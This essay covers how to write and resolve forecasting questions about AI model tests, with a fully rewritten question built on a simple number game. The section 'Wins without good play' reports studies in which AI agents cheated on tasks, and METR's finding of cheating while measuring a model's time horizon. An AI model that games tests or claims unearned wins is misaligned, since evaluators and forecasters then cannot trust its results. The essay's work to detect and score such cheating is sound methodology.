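> The resolver will test the first dated snapshot of GPT-7 that any developer can pay to use without special approval. GPT-7.1 and later versions do not count. If several GPT-7 snapshots become available on the same day, the resolver will choose the one with the highest price for output text. The resolver will finish the test within 30 days. If no snapshot qualifies by 31 December 2027, or if OpenAI withdraws the chosen snapshot before the test is complete, the resolver will annul the question.

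Price is a crude way to pick the main model, but anybody can check it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Developers pay $40 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output from Astra and $10 from Sol. The same-day condition also prevents a resolver from waiting for a stronger model, such as GPT-5 Pro, whose dated snapshot came two months after the original GPT-5.

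### Playing the games

The trial on an older model gives forecasters a baseline. It should cover the whole test so that it can also show whether the harness works.

Even a simple trial can produce a surprise. After the author of the "delve" question on Manifold had tried the request on older models, a trader wrote a program to repeat those trials and counted far fewer replies with the word from GPT-3.5:

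| Model | Author's count | Trader's count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4o could easily be chance, but the one for GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance. The author had used ChatGPT, and the trader suggested that it might be adding hidden instructions that made models more likely to produce the word. The two may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5. Either way, a trial in ChatGPT is a poor guide to a test run through the API, so the author should run both the same way.

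The question's author also needs to save the trial results, because companies retire older models. OpenAI scheduled its remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots and the main GPT-4 ones to shut down in September and October 2026. The Numbers Game question's author had tried those models, so it may now be impossible to check how often they actually made mistakes.

For the real test, the author should publish the script before the release, including the exact prompt, the code that reads replies and the rule for choosing the opponent's moves. If that rule uses a random seed, the author shouldn't be able to choose the seed after seeing how the model plays. One solution is to take the seed from a public lottery draw on a fixed day after the release. The draw is unpredictable, and anyone can use its numbers later to recreate the opponent's moves.

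The author should also announce the start of the test before playing, and count every game from then on. Otherwise, the author could play 20 games, decide that something "felt wrong" and start again. A model that plays 80% of its games cleanly has about a 21% chance of reaching 18 clean games out of 20 in a single set, but about a 50% chance if the author plays three sets and reports only the best.

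Some faults justify a restart, such as a harness that records a different move from the one the model gave. In that case, the author should publish the games so far, explain the fault, correct it and replay the full set with a new seed. The criteria should allow restarts only for faults that other people can see in the records, which excludes strange play by the model.

The log should include every prompt and reply in full, the model name and settings, the time each reply took and any error messages, so that a reader can recount the score without trusting the author. It should be stored somewhere other than the developer's website. OpenAI's Evals platform, for example, which developers use to test models, becomes read-only on 31 October 2026 and shuts down on 30 November. Prompts that developers saved on OpenAI's site for reuse will also become unavailable that day.

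### Games that fail to finish

Some games will end in a timeout, a refusal or an error on the company's servers. *LLM CHESS* excluded timeouts in games against the random mover, to study how models behave when they do reply, but counted them as losses in games against the chess engine, to imitate real use. Both rules suit their purpose, but they can lead to opposite answers to the same forecasting question.

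Leaving out failed games can inflate a model's score if the failures aren't random. A model may, for instance, take longest in the positions it finds hardest. Suppose a model plays 100 games, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. It plays 77 of the easy games without a mistake. Of the hard games, it plays five without a mistake, makes a mistake in five and times out in ten. If timeouts count as failures, the model's score is 82%. If the resolver leaves them out, it is 82 out of 90, or 91%. With a pass mark of 90%, the model passes only if timeouts are left out.

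Replaying the failed games with new random numbers would give about the same 91% on average, so a replay isn't neutral either. A fair rule depends on what caused the failure. If the company's servers reject a request before the model starts work, the tester can send it again. If the model starts and runs out of time, the game should count as a failure. The error message won't always show which happened, so the author should list the messages that allow another attempt.

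A question also needs a rule for refusals. For the "delve" question, the author wrote that they might have to find "some different method" if GPT-5 declined the request, which would have meant running a new experiment after the release. Counting a refusal as a failure is simpler in a fixed-prompt question. If the model refuses in every game, annulling the question is probably fairer, because the result would give no evidence of how well the model plays.

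Sometimes a fallback model answers in place of the model being tested. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI said Fable's results left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had answered. If this happened during a game, one model could play the opening and another the ending. The log should record which model made each move, and the criteria should count moves by a fallback model as failures unless the question is about the whole product.

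A clause for all of this could be quite short:

> If a request returns one of the server errors listed below, the resolver will send it again after ten minutes, up to five times. If the fifth retry also returns one of these errors, the resolver will pause the test for a day. A refusal, a reply from a different model or a reply that takes longer than ten minutes ends the game and counts as a failure. If the model refuses to play in every game, the resolver will annul the question.

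### Wins without good play

Language models that can use tools are sometimes recorded as succeeding at a task they didn't do as intended. In a game, the record might show a win that the model didn't earn by choosing good moves.

In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents on ten kinds of task where cheating was possible. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The researchers created the opportunities to cheat, and a failed attempt could count as cheating, so these rates don't estimate how many ordinary game results are false. But they show that a question writer can't assume a model will play honestly.

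An agent's overall cheating rate also poorly predicts its rate in one kind of task. In board games, DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate was 0% and Grok 4.7's was 100%, although their overall rates were almost the same. The rate also depends on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate across nine categories was 41.6% with its developer's own harness and 96.6% with a general one.

Telling models not to cheat often helped but didn't solve the problem, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after one reminder. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score isn't evidence that an agent doesn't cheat, since the agent may only have passed up the opportunities to cheat that they planned. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models. An author who tries the test on an older model may therefore see no cheating and wrongly conclude that the criteria don't need to mention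 it.

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else in the criteria. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon that June. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the result in three ways. The last two columns show how questions with pass marks of 24 and 100 hours would resolve:

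| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | At least 24 hours? | At least 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that specifies only that method would resolve No with either pass mark. But METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so a careful author would also specify whether an estimate with that warning counts.

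Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the resulting estimate has such a wide interval. Counting cheating as success is worse for a question about ability, because the model then gets credit for tasks it never did in the intended way.

For a game, the best rule is to count an unearned win as a failure and keep the game in the total. Suppose a model has 18 recorded wins in 20 games, but didn't earn four of them. It scores 70% under this rule, 88% if the resolver leaves those four games out, and 90% if they count as wins. The 70% slightly understates the skill of a model that would have won some of those four games anyway, but nobody can know how many.

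The criteria also need to state what help the model may use, since looking something up can be legitimate in one test and cheating in another. A second person should read the logs of the games the model won, because testers tend to look for faults mainly in losses. Giving the model only the tools it needs also helps. In the Numbers Game, a model that can only reply with a number has very few ways to win without playing.

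### A question that needed constant clarification

A resolver may need a lot of judgment even when the result is public, as shown by the Manifold question on whether a language model would become a Pokémon master by the end of 2025. Its creator, Sketchy, required a model to collect every gym badge and beat the Elite Four and the rival in one of the main Pokémon games. The model could make any number of attempts and use custom prompts and files of notes, but it could not have training specific to Pokémon or to video games in general.

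The limit on help from other software was the difficult part. Sketchy wanted the model to have "minimal" help, and thought the route-finding program in Claude's harness was already a little like cheating. Sketchy said that something "roughly twice as bad" might not count. There is no unit for measuring such help, so two people could know every detail of a harness and still disagree about whether it was allowed.

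The page gained seven AI-written summaries of Sketchy's clarifications. The first, on 3 March 2025, repeated the ban on hints about a particular obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May. Sketchy agreed with a commenter that the changes made during the run, such as adding a second Gemini for the boulder puzzles, went well beyond what the criteria allowed, so the run didn't count.

The developer then started a new run with all the earlier improvements. Sketchy ruled on 4 June that this run would count if it finished without further help. Five of the seven summaries date from that day. The boulder solver was now acceptable because it had been there from the start and was a language model rather than an ordinary program.

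The harness also kept a map of everything Gemini had seen, with doors, objects and a calculated list of places it could reach. Sketchy leaned towards allowing this but called the whole arrangement "on the edge". Gemini finished again, and the question resolved Yes on 10 June.

One critic thought the map helped Gemini more like 100 times as much as the route-finder helped Claude. They argued that no model could get through the Safari Zone, where aimless wandering doesn't work, without such a map. The commenter who passed on this objection replied that the map only recorded places Gemini had already explored, so it resembled the notes that the criteria allowed. Sketchy accepted that some people would consider the map too much help, but thought Gemini had still made its own decisions.

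The resolution seems reasonable. The original criteria allowed changes during a run if the model could afterwards complete the game from start to finish without further changes, and the second run tested that. The test was still easier than it might appear, because the developer had built the help around obstacles in the same game. Testing Gemini on a different Pokémon game would have been a much better way to find out whether it could manage without help designed for each problem.

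### Clarifying the rules or sticking to them

The best argument for letting question authors clarify their criteria is that they can't foresee everything. When Sketchy wrote the question, Claude's harness was the obvious example, and the criteria had no rule about a second copy of the model. A resolver who refused to interpret the criteria would have had to guess silently at the end or ask for an annulment. Either would have been worse for traders than a public answer before the run finished.

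But a clarification can change what people have already bet on. Someone who bought No shares in March might have read "minimal" assistance as ruling out a complete map with a list of reachable places. One commenter thought the harness exceeded the limit, but later realised they had misread it as covering help from language models too. By 4 June, traders could watch the second run in progress, so a ruling on whether it counted largely settled the question.

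The timing was the weakest part of Sketchy's handling. On 2 May, Sketchy wrote that the map probably wasn't too much but that they would have to think about it, and they didn't rule clearly until a month later. A resolver who can't answer a question about the criteria immediately should give a date by which they will.

Applying the wording strictly works best when the criteria already cover the case. If the pass mark is 18 and the model scores 17, the resolver shouldn't consider whether it "basically" passed. Clarification is more useful when the model receives a kind of help or fails in a way that the criteria don't cover, but it should come before the result is known and apply equally to every model. If the wording has two reasonable meanings and the result is already known, annulling the question is usually fairer than picking one.

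Sketchy offered to pay people who suggested reasonable improvements to the criteria, which is a cheap way to find gaps early. The disputed rule could have been made more precise by listing what the harness was allowed to show, such as "the current screen as text and a map of places already visited, but no calculated routes". Traders would then have known what they were betting on, even if some disliked the list.

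### When the resolver has something to gain

Discretion becomes a bigger problem if the resolver also bets. A resolver who holds Yes shares gains by declaring Yes. They could also trade just before publishing a clarification that will move the price. Even an honest resolver may be biased toward the reading that pays them.

The Pokémon page doesn't show whether Sketchy bet, but it does show bets by people who took part in the discussion. The commenter who reported Gemini's first finish bought 1,000 mana of Yes shares, and a later commenter who defended the boulder solver bought 500. The first commenter still argued that the run shouldn't count, so a financial interest doesn't always decide what somebody writes.

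After the second finish, another trader pressed for a resolution, saying that they had relied on Sketchy's ruling when betting and that Sketchy couldn't reconsider it now. Sketchy first checked that the harness hadn't changed, but the code wasn't public, so the check relied on reports from the developer and other commenters.

The simplest safeguard is for the resolver not to bet. This reduces trading on a small market, where the author may be one of the few people interested enough to trade. An author who does want to bet should disclose their position, stop trading before the model comes out, and let someone without shares apply the criteria to the logs.

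An outside tester can have a conflict of interest too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. A question that relies on such a report should include a rule for how it resolves if the report is never published.

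The "delve" question left much less room for any of this. The author only had to send one typed sentence ten times and count the replies containing the word in any form. They allowed 30 days but finished the day after GPT-5 came out. None of the replies contained the word, and the pass mark was five.

Those criteria also didn't specify which GPT-5 model would reply under "default settings", and the earlier trials suggest that the choice between ChatGPT and the developers' interface could matter. Traders would have had good reason to argue about both if the count had been four or five. But the count was zero, which left little to dispute, and a doubtful trader could repeat the test in a few minutes.

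It was also far easier to test than a Pokémon game, which can take months and needs a harness with hundreds of small design choices. An author can't make a long game that simple to test, but can still borrow the parts that worked: typed instructions, a plain count and a test that a stranger can repeat.

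## The Numbers Game question rewritten and resolved

The version below is about OpenAI's next generation of models, which has no name yet. An author could copy it after attaching the harness code and filling in the substitute's name. The italicized notes give the reason for each clause and are not part of the question.

Title: Will OpenAI's next generation of GPT avoid simple mistakes in at least 180 of 200 Numbers Games?

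1. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a total that starts at 0. The first player to bring the total to 30 or more wins. *(Anybody can check a game by adding up.)*
2. The resolver will test the first dated snapshot from OpenAI with "GPT" and a version number of 7 or higher in its name. Any developer in the United States must be able to pay to use it without OpenAI approving them individually. A waiting list counts as individual approval, but an identity check open to everyone does not. If several snapshots qualify on the same day, the resolver will choose the one with the highest price for output text. *(The name may be a surprise.)*
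3. The resolver will use the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI offers for the snapshot, switch off all tools and leave every other setting at its default. *(High effort may make the game too easy.)*
4. On each of the model's turns, the harness will start a new conversation and send only this text, with the capitals filled in: "We are playing a game. We take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a total that starts at 0. Whoever brings the total to 30 or more wins. The moves so far are MOVES. The total is TOTAL and it is your turn. Try to win. Write your number in digits, alone on the last line." *(The model gets the rules but no advice.)*
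5. The last line of the reply must contain only a whole number from 1 to 10. The harness will ignore spaces, full stops and asterisks. If it can't read a reply, it will send the same text once more. A second unreadable reply on the same turn, or a reply that takes longer than ten minutes, ends the game. *(One formatting slip shouldn't decide a game.)*
6. While the total is 19 or less, the opponent will play the next number from a list that the attached program draws at random from 1 to 10. From 20 upwards, it will play the smallest number that reaches 30. The program's seed is the five main numbers of the first EuroMillions draw after the snapshot qualifies, in ascending order. *(Nobody can choose convenient numbers.)*
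7. The resolver will play 200 games, each with its own list. The model will move first in the odd-numbered games. *(Moving first slightly changes the odds.)*
8. A game is clean if a player reaches 30, the model makes no unforced mistake and the log doesn't show the model using a tool. It is an unforced mistake to move from a total of 18 or less to a total from 20 to 29, or to fail to reach 30 from a total of 20 or more. No legal move from 19 is a mistake. A game can be clean even if the model loses. *(This covers missed wins.)*
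9. The question resolves Yes if at least 180 games are clean, and No if at least 21 are not. *(Counts are harder to misread than percentages.)*
10. If OpenAI's servers return an error on the attached list, the harness will send the request again every ten minutes, up to five times. If that fails, the resolver will replay the game with the same list after the other games. Any other failed request counts as an unreadable reply. If the log shows that the harness broke these rules, the resolver will correct it and replay all 200 games, with the next EuroMillions draw as the seed. *(Such faults aren't evidence about the model.)*
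11. A snapshot must qualify by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. The author will finish the test within 30 days of the day it qualifies, and publish every prompt, reply and setting. If the author doesn't, SUBSTITUTE will take over from the last published game and finish within another 30 days. *(Authors sometimes disappear.)*
12. The resolver will annul the question only if no snapshot qualifies in time, OpenAI offers no way to switch off the tools, the model refuses to play in every game, or the substitute's 30 days end before the finished games settle the answer. *(A closed list leaves less to argue about.)*

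### What a random mover would score

The new opponent takes every immediate win, which slightly raises the chance baseline. The calculation changes only when the tested player faces a total of 19 and must leave a total from 20 to 29. The original opponent could fail to win from there, giving the player another turn and a chance to miss a win, so a random mover at 19 finished the game without a mistake only 88% of the time. Against the new opponent the figure is 100%, because the game ends at once.

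If the opponent moves from 18, it leaves a total from 19 to 28, each equally likely. A random mover's chance of a clean finish is then (1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9)/10 = 0.55, compared with 0.538 before. Working back to a total of 0 gives these results:

| Tested player | Clean games, moving first | Clean games, moving second | Average in 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 28.5% | 30.3% | 59 |
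| Always adds 1 | 17.3% | 17.4% | 35 |
| Looks one move ahead | 100% | 100% | 200 |

The random mover's total has a standard deviation of about 6, so it has no realistic chance of reaching 180. The player that always adds 1 improves much more, from 5% to 17%. Most of its clean games are now losses from 19, which end before it can miss a win.

### Whether 180 is too easy

The pass mark is more likely to be too easy than too hard. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine language models play a version of Nim in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. Like the Numbers Game, Nim has a winning strategy based on arithmetic.

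Each model played 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, and switched sides halfway. Models used high reasoning effort if that setting was available. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won every game, and GLM-5.2 won 99. GPT-5 mini had the lowest score, 88.

A model can win without playing cleanly, but the results against a perfect Nim player support the same conclusion. GPT-5 nano, one of the smaller models, chose a best move 95.5% of the time in positions where a mistake was possible. In the Numbers Game, a player that looks one move ahead could make a mistake on an average of about 1.7 turns per game, so a model needs to get about 94% of those turns right to average 90% clean games. At high effort, OpenAI's next flagship would very probably pass.

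The outcome is less certain at the lowest effort setting. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 mini chose a best move 92.2% of the time at high effort and 75.8% at low effort. But Rada and Lisý compared effort levels only in tic-tac-toe, and a newer model may play the Numbers Game well at any setting, so the question's author still has to try the question on a current model.

Formatting errors could also bring a good player below 180. Suppose a model makes four moves per game and its unreadable replies are independent. If 14.4% of its replies were unreadable, the rate Pleiss and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6's chess notation, it would fail 46% of its games without a retry and 8% with one. That 8% is 16 of 200 games, so the model could make mistakes in only four others and still pass. At the 0.67% rate of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, one retry practically removes the problem. Rates in this game should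 be lower, because a single number is easier to write than a chess move.

### Four invented results

Suppose 188 of the model's 200 games are clean. The answer is Yes, because 188 is above 180. The 95% interval for the model's true rate of clean games is about 90% to 97%. If it lost 20 of the clean games because the opponent left it on 19, the answer is still Yes, and no judgement is needed.

In a second test, the resolver has 179 clean games, 17 that are not clean, and four that server errors interrupted. The result depends on how the resolver treats those four games. Counting them as failures gives 179 out of 200, or 89.5%. Leaving them out gives 179 out of 196, or 91.3%. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2*, network errors "will not be counted", which doesn't settle whether the model gets another attempt.

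The rewritten question requires the resolver to replay the four games. The model needs only one clean game, which it would almost certainly get with a true rate of 91.3%. Even a random mover would get one about 75% of the time. If three are clean, the total is 182 and the answer is Yes. If the servers still aren't working when the substitute's time runs out, the resolver annuls the question, since the final count could have been anything from 179 to 183. The resolver uses the author's list of server errors to decide which failures qualify, and needs to exercise judgement only if an error message on the list has more than one cause.

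A model that runs code despite the ban is harder to deal with. Suppose it avoids unforced mistakes in 194 games, but the log shows that it ran code in 20 of them. Those 20 don't count as clean, so only 174 do, and the question resolves No. It would wrongly resolve Yes if the resolver ignored the ban and counted all 194, or left the 20 games out of the total and counted 174 out of 180 (97%).

The resolver first has to find out why the code tool was available. If their own harness switched it on, they must replay all 200 games. If the harness switched it off and OpenAI's software ran code anyway, the No stands, unless OpenAI offers no way to prevent this. The log should show which settings the harness sent, but deciding whether another setting would have worked may take some judgement. The resolver would not notice code that OpenAI ran without recording it in the reply.

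The fourth model is announced in October 2027, but only selected customers can use it until 4 January 2028. No snapshot has qualified by the deadline, so the resolver annuls the question, even if the author had early access and saw the model play 200 clean games. An open waiting list wouldn't count either, although Polymarket accepted one for its question about GPT-5's release, because a resolver on a waiting list can't play any games. The resolver would still need to use judgement if OpenAI asked every customer to describe their plans and then accepted almost all of them.

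Identifying an unnamed model also involves a compromise. Orrery's *Will the next GPT model released by OpenAI debut at a score* accepts any model on a leaderboard that is attributed to OpenAI and has "GPT" in its displayed name. Under that rule, a minor update to GPT-6 could resolve the Numbers Game question, so the rewritten question requires a GPT model numbered 7 or higher. This requirement is clear, but if a small GPT-7 model came out a week before the main one, the resolver would have to test the small one, which would disappoint some forecasters.

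### Where annulment is possible

A loose annulment rule can encourage traders to exploit ambiguity. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes a trader who notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, bets on whichever reading pays more. If the creator rules the other way, the trader demands an N/A resolution. The closed list of conditions for annulment makes this harder.

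On Manifold, though, the author would still need a moderator to annul the question. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, creators can resolve a question to a percentage themselves, but that doesn't refund traders. At 50%, someone who had paid 0.70 mana for a Yes share would lose 0.20 mana, even though nobody had tested the model.

Metaculus lets authors resolve their own private questions. An author can invite up to 19 other people to forecast on one, although the points don't count towards their overall Metaculus scores. A private question would suit a small group that wants to forecast the test without depending on moderators.

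The substitute is necessary on either site. Manifold's moderators treat a creator as inactive after two weeks without a bet, comment or new question. They can then resolve the question if the answer is obvious, but it won't be obvious until somebody has played the 200 games.

### Checks before posting

Few traders will read all twelve clauses. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that it is very hard to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline question, and that demanding so much precision would put many authors off. The author can find most mismatches and faults by trying the question out first:

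- Play all 200 games with the best current model and resolve the question from the log. If the model already reaches 180, use a higher pass mark or count only perfect play. At the roughly 2,000 tokens per move that GPT-5.4 used for Nim at high effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million, 800 moves would cost about $65.
- Run a random mover through the harness for 10,000 games, half of them moving first. About 29% should be clean. A result near 59% means that the harness isn't counting missed wins.
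- Send the harness replies such as "12", "7.", a 7 in bold, "I pick 7" and a blank line, and compare what it does with the criteria.
- Disconnect the internet during a game, then check that the log records the failure and the harness handles it as the criteria require.
- Show somebody only the title and ask what a Yes would mean. If their answer differs from the criteria, change the title.
- Give two people the same trial log, including a few spoiled games, and ask them to resolve the question separately.
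- Ask the substitute to play five games using only the posted files and their own account.
- Send the four annulment conditions to the site's moderators and ask whether they would annul in each case.
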